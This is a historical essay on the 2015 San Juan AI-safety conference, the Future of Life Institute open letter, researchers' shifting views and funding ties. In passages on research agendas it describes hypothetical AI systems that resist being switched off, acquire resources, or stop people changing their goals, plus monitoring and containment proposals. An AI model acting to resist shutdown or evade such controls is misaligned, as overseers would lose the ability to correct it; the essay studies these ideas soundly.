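The main reason Selman gave was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had spent decades on programs that reason and plan, but most of these had to be given a description of the world. Such a program can work out how to fetch a cup if told that the cup is on the table, but a robot cannot carry out the plan if it cannot recognise a cup. Selman said that Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, had driven around "blind". Once machines could recognise what was in front of them, engineers could connect perception to all the older methods, and he expected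 the combination to be a "game changer".

Deep learning was his second reason. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but to succeed they had needed computers several orders of magnitude more powerful and far more data, rather than a new theory. He took this as support for what he called the "hardware hypothesis" of the roboticist Moravec. If he was right, it helps explain why the slow pace that panel members remarked on in 2009 was a poor guide to the following years.

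He also listed large engineering teams, such as the one behind IBM's question-answering system Watson, and commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu "at a scale never seen before in our field". On this account, companies helped change researchers' minds by contributing to progress, which is different from inventing a danger. A boom can also distort judgment, since researchers and their employers both gain when people believe the field is moving fast.

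Selman wrote that more researchers now saw human-level AI "and beyond" approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". People who cite the conference as the moment when AI researchers accepted the danger tend to conflate these two claims. Someone can expect powerful machines sooner and still think they will be easy to control, or that nobody can do useful work on control yet.

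His own modest proposal was for safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within set limits, through either mathematical proof or a second AI program that monitors the first. He put this under the heading "Friendly AI by design" and credited Russell, although the phrase "friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's. The AAAI panel had also wanted research on verification, so his views on remedies had changed rather little.

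He had not become an alarmist either. A few days after the conference, he told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", and that studying it was a job for a few people. He reasoned that difficulty often grows much faster than resources. If each extra variable in a problem doubles the work needed to solve it, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A machine that designed a much faster successor might gain just as little.

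This is a better argument against an intelligence explosion than anything in the interim report, but it is hard to reconcile with the hardware hypothesis, since vastly more computing power did make deep learning, an old method, work. The two are compatible if extra computing power helps with some problems and not others, but the argument then depends on which kind of problem designing AI is, and Selman could not have known that in 2015. He sounded more troubled in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), where he said of the systems researchers were creating, "we cannot understand their impact."

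His claim about "a good fraction" of researchers is harder to assess because he cited no survey, and nobody had asked the same researchers the same question in 2009 and 2015. As a professor, he was well placed to hear what colleagues thought, but his claim was still an impression.

### Russell, Sutton, Mitchell and Bostrom

Of the AI professors whose slides are public, Russell went furthest in taking superintelligence seriously. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he granted that few AI researchers believed it was imminent, but argued that breakthroughs are hard to predict and gave nuclear energy as an example. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good reply to anyone who is certain that AI is far off, but it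 gives no reason to expect a breakthrough soon, because the many dismissals that turned out to be right are rarely retold.

Russell warned that a machine could do harm without malice, by competently pursuing the wrong goal. If the goal omits something people value, he said, the machine's best plan often pushes that thing to an extreme. For example, a heating system told only to minimise the fuel bill will switch the heating off in January, because keeping people warm uses fuel and isn't part of its goal. He also repeated Omohundro's point about self-preservation and acquiring resources.

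Russell proposed that machines learn people's values by watching what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. A heating system, for example, would learn from a family turning up the dial every winter evening. Russell admitted that behaviour is sometimes a poor guide, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed and disagree with one another, but said there is an enormous amount of it to learn from. He wanted this work to be routine in AI research, just as work on containment is in nuclear fusion research.

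Russell treated commerce as part of the problem. He spoke of an "industry arms race" in which small improvements are worth billions once a product is good enough to use, and he argued for starting early because "commercial and military momentum will only increase". Google's general counsel was among the participants, so Russell does not appear to have tailored his message to please the companies.

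In *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, put the chance of human-level AI at 25 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040, with a 10 per cent chance that it would never come. He rejected the idea of controlling such machines. He thought economic incentives were too strong for anyone to forbid or control them. He also argued that keeping them obedient would be slavery, and that "super-intelligent slaves" would become super-intelligent adversaries. He believed people should share power and give up their "sense of entitlement".

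Sutton defined a slave as someone who works against their will. His argument is a fair objection to locking up a machine that wants something else, but Russell hoped to build machines that would want what people want and so would not need to be locked up. The argument applies to Russell only if that project fails, or if it is wrong to give a mind such wants. Sutton also projected from past trends that a computer would be world champion at the board game Go in 2025. DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

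Mitchell's slides, *Raising a Computer*, contain nothing about risk. He spoke in the session that had postponed questions about risk, so the omission is not evidence that he dismissed the subject. He described NELL, a program that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010 and had collected 90 million candidate beliefs, such as which river flows through which city. He listed goals and "self-reflection" among the abilities NELL still lacked, and planned to include both in its later education. Omohundro's argument did not yet apply to NELL without these abilities, but it might apply to the program Mitchell hoped to build.

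Much of Bostrom's talk, *The Road Ahead*, was about organisation. He wanted progress on the theory of control, trained specialists whom AI projects could hire, and trust between those specialists and AI developers. He showed his survey's estimates of when human-level machines would arrive, but the posted slides leave out its estimates of catastrophe. He also proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, which he said was consistent with "commercial rewards for work along the way". Russell saw commercial momentum as a reason to hurry, but Bostrom was looking for terms that companies could accept, and he named DeepMind and Vicarious among the places where safety research should happen.

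### Technical results, arguments or the guest list

Technical results probably account for most of the change that Selman reported. He gave them as the reasons himself, and they came between the two meetings. Russell told Khatchadourian that pretty much everyone he talked to had seen progress they did not expect. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher who was in San Juan three months later, predicted that teaching a machine to describe a picture would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. Google announced a program that captioned photographs the following month. Experts could react differently to the same result, however. Poggio was unmoved, and said the program didn't understand what it saw.

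New arguments are a less likely explanation. The AAAI panel had remained sceptical even though Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's arguments were already in print, and the core of Bostrom's book was much the same. But the machines in the argument now seemed less remote. A warning that such machines may be hard to control is easy to set aside while nobody can build them. The arguments did shape what people then proposed. Image recognition by itself gives researchers no reason to study machines' goals, and Russell's talk follows Omohundro quite closely on that point.

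The guest list, rather than a change of mind, explains much of the difference in mood between the meetings. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, includes many staff of institutes that existed to study existential risks. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that one AI researcher in ten was seriously worried in both 2009 and 2015. A meeting of 25 such researchers would contain two or three worried people. A meeting of 45 ordinary researchers and 25 institute staff, all of them worried, would contain about 30. The worried share would rise from 10 to 42 per cent without anyone having changed their mind.

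FLI invited people from beyond its own circle. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that the guests were "not people who are usually in the same room", and that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. As the host, he had some interest in playing up their differences, but the programme supports his claim that the group was mixed. The Future of Humanity Institute, which sent much of its research staff, was delighted that the AI community was giving its kind of work "greater attention and acceptance". It had been campaigning for this, so its account is better evidence of its own hopes than of what the other guests thought.

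The fairest test would compare the views of the same people at both meetings. Five of the AAAI panel's 25 members took part in the San Juan conference: Selman, Mitchell, Margaret Boden, David Parkes and Thomas Dietterich, by then president of the AAAI. Horvitz helped to plan the conference but is not on the list of participants. Boden and Parkes are not on the programme, and Dietterich appears only as a panellist on law, so the programme and slides do not show whether those three had changed their minds.

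Mitchell's view of progress had changed over the longer run. He told Khatchadourian that he no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew. He reasoned that if intelligence consists of a million separate tricks, human-level AI is very far away, but if it comes from a couple of dozen general mechanisms, researchers might already have most of them. Computer vision had succeeded without a million tricks, which made the second possibility more credible. Like Selman, Mitchell was talking about how close human-level AI was, and neither man said that he now expected a catastrophe. Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel, did not attend and was still dismissing the fear in 2015.

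Outside the conference the shift was limited too. Khatchadourian found that most of the researchers who had begun to take such questions seriously were working on privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom was dismayed and feared that these subjects would "swallow up" the longer-term ones. *Stuart Russell on the long term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015), written for FLI, summarises a lecture from that spring in which Russell was still answering mainstream AI colleagues who dismissed the concern altogether.

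## The 2015 open letter: what its signatures do and do not show

On 11 January 2015, six days after the San Juan conference ended, FLI published a four-paragraph letter about AI research. Many of the best-known researchers in AI signed it. They agreed to something quite modest, although people who say that the field accepted the danger that year often cite their signatures.

### The four paragraphs

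The Future of Life Institute's open letter on *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) opens with twenty years of work on systems that perceive and act, and with successes such as speech recognition. According to its second paragraph, once such abilities leave the laboratory, "even small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money", which attracts more investment. The letter calls this a "virtuous cycle". Russell had made almost the same observation in San Juan but called it an arms race.

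The open letter claims a "broad consensus" only that AI research is progressing steadily and will probably affect society increasingly. It says the benefits might include an end to disease and poverty, and mentions the dangers only as "potential pitfalls".

The third paragraph contains the request for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and the sentence closest to a warning, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An engineer who builds speech recognisers could read that sentence as a call for fewer bugs, and Yudkowsky could read it as the whole problem of giving a superintelligence the right goal, so both could sign the letter.

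The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence" or "risk", and its writers don't ask for a law, a pause or any limit on companies. In its far more demanding statement of September 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

The letter mentions the AAAI panel as a forerunner that grew out of the same wish to make AI benefit society. This is true, but it leaves out that AAAI had also asked the panel to respond to fears of losing control of AI, and that most of the panel's response was reassuring.

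### The research priorities document

FLI attached a 12-page document with nearly the same title. Its main authors were Russell, FLI's president Tegmark, and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute, who had earlier worked at Google. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), thanks Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of Vicarious and Horvitz of Microsoft, among others, for their comments. The letter shares whole sentences with the document's introduction, so the same people probably drafted both. The main authors worked at universities, but people from companies read the draft and could suggest changes.

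The short-term agenda starts with economics and law. Its questions include which jobs will disappear and in what order, whether measures such as GDP per head miss much of what automation does to people, and whether weapons that choose their own targets can comply with humanitarian law. The rest is computer science under four headings, and the long-term agenda repeats all four for much more capable systems.

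| Heading | What it asks | Short-term example | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving that a system stays safe after it rewrites itself |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | A vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt so that it can collect it again | Giving a powerful system aims that match people's values |
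| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Defending AI systems against hackers | Building a "container" for a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Passing control between a car and its driver | Building a system that does not resist being switched off |

The difference between the first two headings is important because a proof of safety shows only that the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. A car proven to stop in time on a dry road may still crash on ice, because the assumption has failed. The vacuum cleaner met its requirement, which was to pick up as much dirt as possible, but its makers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can show that a requirement is the wrong one, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

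Verification becomes harder still if a machine can redesign itself. Ideally it would first prove that its successor will be safe. But the successor will act on its own proofs, so the first machine has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same kind of logic, the machine has to prove that its own logic is sound, which Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out for any consistent system of sufficient power. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this problem. It undermines Yudkowsky's hope that machines could prove their own changes safe before making them.

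The long-term part on control mostly restates Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument in cautious language. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off or given another task, and on ways to keep a system from gathering too many resources. One such way is to give later rewards much less weight than earlier ones. For example, a robot might earn one point a day, with the option of earning nothing for three days while it acquires equipment that permanently doubles its daily points. If each day's points count for 99 per cent as much as the previous day's, carrying on is worth 100 points and acquiring the equipment about 194. If they count for half as much, carrying on is worth 2 points and acquiring the equipment only 0.5, so the robot doesn't acquire it. But a robot that discounts later rewards this steeply would be useless for any job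 that takes a month.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" defends the long-term agenda by analogy with home insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will burn down. It argues that the chance of machines surpassing people at most mental work need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, and that few researchers would confidently call it negligible. As examples of experts who wrongly dismissed a technology, it cites Rutherford on atomic energy and the Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before the first satellite. The analogy is fair about probability but makes the research seem more dependable than it was, because an insurer pays if the house burns, whereas nobody knew in 2015 whether work on control would reduce the danger at all.

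*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* covers an intelligence explosion in one paragraph at the end, made up mostly of quotations. It quotes the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", then the panel's call for more research. An ellipsis between the two replaces the rest of the sceptical sentence, in which the panel also doubted a large-scale loss of control. In the version dated 23 January 2015, "some panelists" wanted a better definition of the term. The published version has "panelists", probably because of an editing slip. Both changes make the panel look a little more sympathetic to the agenda than it was.

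### From 70 signatures to 11,251

In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge counted over 70 signatures on the first day and described the signatories as AI scientists and AI safety researchers. A day later, the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds. The University of Georgia newsletter reported more than 6,000 later that year, and Russell and colleagues reported more than 8,000. The counter on FLI's page now shows 11,251, although the text below it still says "over 8,000".

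Anyone could sign online, as the newsletter pointed out. When AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with nearly 7,000 signatures, the editor listed artists, film-makers and health-care professionals among the signatories. The growth from the first 70 signatures to the final 11,251 therefore measures publicity and is almost no evidence of how many AI researchers agreed.

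The date on FLI's page, 28 October 2015, is also misleading. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced the letter for FLI on 11 January, and Musk tweeted a link to it the same day, according to Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015). The October date may reflect a later change to the website. The nine-month difference matters in a dispute about whether the concern came before the companies, because a letter from late October would look like a prelude to the founding of OpenAI in December.

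The magazine's online record misleadingly lists the letter's first ten signatories as its authors, so the citation reads Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), *Letter to the Editor*. Six of those ten worked for Microsoft, DeepMind or Vicarious, and anyone relying on the citation would conclude that company employees wrote most of the letter.

### What a signature meant

Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, as did LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who now calls the danger overblown, and Etzioni, who was still dismissing the fear later that year. FLI's list also includes Jen-Hsun Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. At least seven of the AAAI panel's 25 members signed: Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Mitchell, Boden, Parkes and Etzioni. Either all seven had changed their minds since 2009 or a sceptic could sign without difficulty, and the second is much more likely.

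A signature on the 2015 letter is weak evidence of belief in existential risk, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. If 30 per cent of AI researchers took the risk seriously, and 90 per cent of those and 70 per cent of the others would sign when asked, about 36 per cent of signatories would take the risk seriously, only slightly above the 30 per cent in the whole field. The one-sentence statement of 2023 is better evidence of its signatories' beliefs because it mentions extinction, and someone who thought extinction impossible would have had no reason to sign it.

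The names do show that the subject had become respectable. In 2009 AAAI assembled a panel without Bostrom, Vinge or anyone from machine ethics. Six years later the president of AAAI and the heads of research at Google and Facebook signed the same letter as Yudkowsky. They may not have shared his concerns, but few AI researchers would have risked signing alongside him if they had thought those concerns disgraceful.

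The list is also poor evidence that the concern was independent of industry. Ten of the first 16 people listed in the magazine worked at least part of the time for companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM. But it is hard to see much commercial motive in what they signed. The letter did not commit their employers to anything, and its only promise about AI was of great benefits, which a company could have promised in a press release.

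### Dietterich and Horvitz

The second and third signatories listed are Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz, who was president when the AAAI panel met. Fifteen days after the letter appeared, they published their own statement, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They noted that some people foresaw superintelligent systems threatening humanity's survival, and remarked that new technologies naturally "generate new anxieties". Horvitz had also described these fears as anxieties in 2009.

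Readers disagreed at once about what the statement meant. In *Misleading title removed*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the first poster quoted the statement's claim that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction" as proof that Dietterich and Horvitz, two leading researchers, were playing down the risk. Others replied that he had stopped in the middle of a paragraph. In the next sentences, the two researchers wrote that "greater efforts are needed" on programming errors, cyberattacks and machines that take orders too literally. One of them added that both men had signed FLI's letter. Each side had quoted the statement accurately. Dietterich and Horvitz thought that AI posed several ordinary dangers but that the doomsday scenarios were far-fetched.

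Horvitz was blunter in a video from the same month. BBC News' *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quotes him on the concern that people might lose control of some kinds of intelligence: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen". HuffPost UK presented this as a disagreement with Hawking and mentioned the open letter that Hawking and Musk had signed. Horvitz had signed it too. In the same interview he said that more than a quarter of his laboratory's resources went into AI and that AI would be the next great battlefield among technology companies, so his employer had a good deal to gain from the public staying calm about AI.

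In October 2015 the two men wrote a longer article for *Communications of the ACM*, a journal for computing professionals. Dietterich and Horvitz's *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) describes five classes of risk:

1. Bugs, including failures when a system meets a situation that its designers did not foresee.
2. Cyberattacks, for instance by someone who tampers with the data from which a system learns.
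3. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a machine carries out an order literally. A car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour.
4. Shared control, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing.
5. Effects on jobs and on the distribution of wealth.

Dietterich and Horvitz treat loss of control to a superintelligence separately from the five risks and judge it "very small and far in the future". They still want computer scientists to keep investigating it, including the possibility of a temporary loss of control, and to develop safeguards if the danger proves significant. Their position is much the same as the AAAI panel's in 2009, although the phrase about science fiction no longer appears. Neither gives a numerical estimate of the risk.

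Their third class is closer to Bostrom's worry than their separate treatment of the two suggests. They write that many stories of superintelligences out of control are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, and that an autonomous system in charge of weapons or financial markets need not be very intelligent to be dangerous. They propose that the machine work out what people mean, and stop and ask when it is unsure. That should work for the car, which gains nothing by misleading its passengers. It does not answer Bostrom, because his machine may understand what people meant and still have a different goal.

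Dietterich explained why he doubted an intelligence explosion in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), an essay for the website Edge. He argued that it could not happen by accident, because a machine would have to repeat four steps: (1) run experiments on the world, (2) use them to find shortcuts through problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, (3) design new computers and algorithms around those shortcuts, and (4) give its creations the freedom and resources to do the same. He thought the first and third steps feasible, and he did not count on the second to fail, since few computer scientists would claim that their field had run out of shortcuts. He placed the danger in the fourth step and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

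In a video about *Rise of Concerns about AI*, the October 2015 article in Communications of the ACM, Dietterich mocked the idea that putting enough "smartonium" in one place would set off a chain reaction. This doesn't quite address Yudkowsky's version of the analogy, which concerned how many further improvements each improvement leads to, not how much AI is in one place. Dietterich's second step is relevant to that question, because without new shortcuts each improvement would be much harder to find than the last.

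Dietterich's solution was to limit the resources that an automated designer can give to its designs. He called this easy and noted that engineers do it every day when they test new devices. But it is easy only while the people in charge want the limit, and a company that expects to lose a race may not. Dietterich also admitted that regulation of the third step would be difficult to enforce.

Neither man saw a conflict between doubting that a catastrophe would happen and wanting research on it. In March 2015, Dietterich said in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) that the real risks were less dramatic than some people imagined. In the same article, he welcomed Musk's recent gift to FLI for AI safety research.

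### Objections in public, and Russell's replies

Other researchers wanted people to stop worrying altogether. In November 2014 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot and Rethink Robotics, wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress on the far larger task of building a machine with feelings and a will of its own. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared working to prevent evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars.

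Russell replied to the first objection on Edge the same month. He argued, as he did again in San Juan, that consciousness is beside the point because a machine with the wrong objective can do harm without malice. This is a good reply to the part about feelings, but it doesn't address Brooks's estimate of the time. Russell's only response to that was the general point that experts' confident dismissals have often proved wrong. In three lines on his website, quoted in the blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he argued that AI is likely to succeed, that unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits, and that researchers should ask what they can do now to improve the odds.

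Russell answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, writing that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Russell's argument is stronger in one respect, because several companies in 2015 were openly trying to build human-level AI, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. But Ng's joke also suggests that work done too early is wasted because nobody yet knows what the problem will look like. The best reply is the research priorities document itself, which lets readers judge whether the proposed projects made sense in 2015. The work on verifying software plainly did, though the work on self-modifying machines was more of a gamble.

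Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, was the most categorical. "There is no existential threat", he said in Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015). He was speaking of the coming decades, and added that "we can easily change direction" if a new threat appeared. His opponents denied this last claim. Omohundro and Bostrom had both argued that a capable machine would have reason to stop people from changing its direction. Hawkins might still be right if the threat appeared early, in machines too weak to resist.

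Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the enslavement or destruction of humanity by machines "purely science fiction". Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, reports that he relied on computational complexity, as Selman and Dietterich also did. The argument may count against a sudden intelligence explosion, but it is a weaker reason to think machines could never far surpass people, because people don't find exact solutions to computationally hard problems either. A delivery company cannot be certain of finding the shortest route through a thousand towns, but a program that reliably comes within 2 per cent of it will beat any human planner.

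Some critics even called the research agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest" the label in the published version. The passage is missing from the 23 January version, so they probably added it in response to the reaction over the following months. The letter praises AI so warmly that the charge is hard to sustain, though people who had only seen the headlines may have found it easier to believe.

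Brooks, Ng, Hawkins and Horvitz all worked for companies that were developing AI or robots, and all four told the public not to fear AI. These four cannot be treated as representative of the industry, because reporters chose several of them for disagreeing with Musk and Hawking, and DeepMind's founders took the opposite view. But in the winter of 2014–15, a reader could easily find someone from an AI company saying that AI was harmless.

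### How a mild letter became a warning of doom

The day after the letter appeared, CNET ran Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, which opens with a "sociopathic supercomputer". BBC News' headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, described a pledge that nobody had made. The Irish site Silicon Republic, in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015), reported a deal "to keep AI from ending humanity" beside a picture of the Terminator. The text below Gizmodo's headline, *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, was more careful and stated that the signatories were not calling for a ban.

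A writer for Popular Science called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused other journalists of lying about it. He noted that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted any of the researchers behind it. Selman told him that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by searching too far into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

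The reporters had misread the letter, but they were partly right about its organisers. FLI did exist partly to prevent catastrophes that could wipe out humanity, as the BBC said, and the attached document did include superintelligence. Musk had promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and in the video announcing it he described scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". Popular Science soon had to add an update, in which the writer conceded that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Selman's account of the letter's purpose probably described his own purpose honestly, but Musk clearly had a different one.

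Newspapers and websites exaggerated the letter, so AI companies did not need to. The Popular Science writer blamed haste and the desire for readers, and noted that nearly every story named Musk and Hawking, although neither man did AI research. FLI did not disown the coverage. Its announcement of the letter lists the BBC and CNET stories as samples, along with the Popular Science article that criticized them.

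## Who paid and who employed the participants

Reporters named Musk in nearly every story about the 2015 letter because he was famous, and he was also an important donor. On 15 January, four days after the letter appeared, he pledged $10 million to FLI for the kind of research the letter called for. Commercial interests could have influenced the debate through donors like him and through the employers of the people who assessed the danger.

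### Employers of the AAAI panel

AAAI's list of the panel's 25 members leaves out their employers. The programme for the July 2009 briefing, on IJCAI's website, names the employers of eight members. Horvitz worked for Microsoft and the other seven worked for universities, including Cornell, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. McAllester led an academic institute, so eight of the first nine members were academics.

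The other 16 include Boden, Grosz and Veloso, all long-standing professors. The most likely exceptions are Tom Dean and Sebastian Thrun, who both worked for Google at some point. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) lists Thrun under Udacity, Google and Stanford, but that was four years after the AAAI panel met. If both men already worked at Google in February 2009, three of the 25 members (12 per cent) worked for companies. Company staff would have been a majority only if 12 of the other 16 worked for companies, which is hard to believe.

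The low count may understate Microsoft's influence, because Horvitz, one of the 25 panelists, commissioned the study, chaired it and co-wrote its only report. People also moved between universities and companies, so a professor on the panel could have worked for a company before or after the study. Selman had come to Cornell from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and by 2015 Ng was at Baidu.

### Employers of the San Juan participants

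Companies had a much larger share of the scientific committee that planned the San Juan conference, with five of its 11 members. Four of the five worked for Google, which had owned DeepMind for almost a year. The other six members were professors, but an article on the Oxford Martin School's website names one of them, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, as a member of the ethics board of Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up. He may have joined the board after the conference.

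FLI's booklet has biographies of 77 participants. The table lists each person once, by main current job. Where a biography gives no employer, the employer comes from the conference programme or general knowledge. A company job takes precedence over a university post, so Laurent Orseau, an associate professor in Paris who had joined DeepMind in September 2014, counts as company staff. Doctoral students and retired professors count under universities. "AI companies" means Google (with DeepMind) and Vicarious. Firms that sold machine learning to particular industries are under "other firms".

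| Main affiliation | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 42 | Russell, Bostrom, Mitchell and others |
| AI companies | 13 | 11 from Google and DeepMind, 2 from Vicarious |
| Other firms and investors | 13 | Musk, Tallinn, two from the venture-capital firm Founders Fund and others |
| Non-profits | 9 | 5 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute); 1 each from FLI, GiveWell, Leverage Research and the Allen Institute for Brain Science |

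Some of these placements are debatable. Joscha Bach's biography calls him an entrepreneur in Berlin, while the programme lists him at MIT. Neil Jacobstein taught at Singularity University, which is not a university in the ordinary sense. The table lists both men under other firms, and moving them to the university group would raise its total from 42 to 44. At least five of the 42 also had business interests: Brynjolfsson advised technology firms, Hanson was chief scientist at the prediction-market firm Consensus Point, Adrian Weller invested in start-ups, and Marin Soljačić and Alexander Wissner-Gross had founded companies. Without those five, the total would be 37. On any reasonable count, about half of the participants were academics and about a sixth worked for AI companies.

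Many of the university participants did work that depended on concern about existential risk. Thirteen of the 42 held posts at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) or FLI, or had helped to found one of them. Together with the five from MIRI, FLI's own researcher, and Tallinn and Richard Mallah from the firms, 21 participants had ties to risk organisations, compared with 13 from AI companies.

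Excluding those 13, who include Hanson, a research associate at FHI, leaves 29 university participants. Four of them had the business interests described above, and two more, Russell and Francesca Rossi, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. The remaining 23, about 30 per cent of the 77, had no listed stake on either side. They were the closest the conference had to disinterested judges, but there is little public record of what most of them thought of the danger.

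The booklet is an incomplete record of who came. The group photograph's caption names 79 people, seven of whom have no biography in the booklet: Sam Harris, Mason Hartman, JB Straubel, Sam Teller, Riva-Melissa Tez, Marilyn Thompson and Susan Young. Young was one of the local organisers and Straubel worked for Tesla. Five people with biographies are missing from the photograph (Benja Fallenstein, Nicholas Hay, Christof Koch, Betsy Masiello and Luke Nosek), and they may have stayed away or missed the picture. Horvitz and Norvig appear in neither the booklet nor the photograph, so two of the committee's five company members probably did not attend. Even if all seven people without biographies had worked for AI companies, company staff would have made up 20 of 84 participants, or 24 per cent.

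At least four of the 11 people from Google were not there as researchers. Kent Walker was the company's general counsel, Masiello managed strategy for its public policy team, and Steve Crossan ran its social projects in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Charina Choi handled executive communications for Google's research division and was helping to shape its "vision and strategy for artificial intelligence".

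These job titles show that Google expected AI to raise questions of law and public relations, but they are weaker evidence of regulatory capture. Walker spoke on the panel about law, which started from liability for self-driving cars, a product Google was developing. Google therefore had good reason to send its lawyer whether it wanted to spread alarm about AI or contain it.

### Donors to the risk organisations

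No AI company appears among the conference's funders. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists Tallinn, itself and CSER as the sources of money and organisational support. Tallinn had helped to found both FLI and CSER, so the three are less separate than they look. He had been a founding engineer of Skype and also gave money to FHI and MIRI.

Technology money had reached the field much earlier. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. He then came to think that AI might be dangerous, and by 2005 the institute was working on the risk. Since its first donors paid for faster progress, they are unlikely to have wanted a frightening story about AI.

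Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a supporter in 2006. That February he offered $100,000 to match other people's donations, and in 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. These figures come from Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a web page about longevity organisations, which puts the foundation's total gifts at over $1,627,000. It is a weak source for exact amounts, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* confirms that the Thiel Foundation gave at least $500,000.

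MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Tallinn with $1,631,447. This lifetime total has no dates and includes matching funds that his gifts attracted, so it doesn't show how much he had given by 2015. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history, but a few donors gave a large share of the money.

FHI had both university backing and private money. It belonged to the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had endowed with money he made from books and consulting on information technology. Dewey held a fellowship at FHI named after the technology investor Alexander Tamas, and the insurer Amlin worked with the institute on a project about systemic risk. An insurer has a commercial interest in knowing how likely disasters are, but little to gain from exaggerating the danger of AI.

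### Musk's gift and the grants of July 2015

Musk explained his $10 million donation by pointing to the open letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The letter can't have been the whole reason, because he had already called AI the biggest existential threat in October. When CSER (2015) announced the gift, it noted that he was also one of its advisers. He had probably wanted to make the donation anyway, and most of the researchers whose signatures he cited didn't share his fear.

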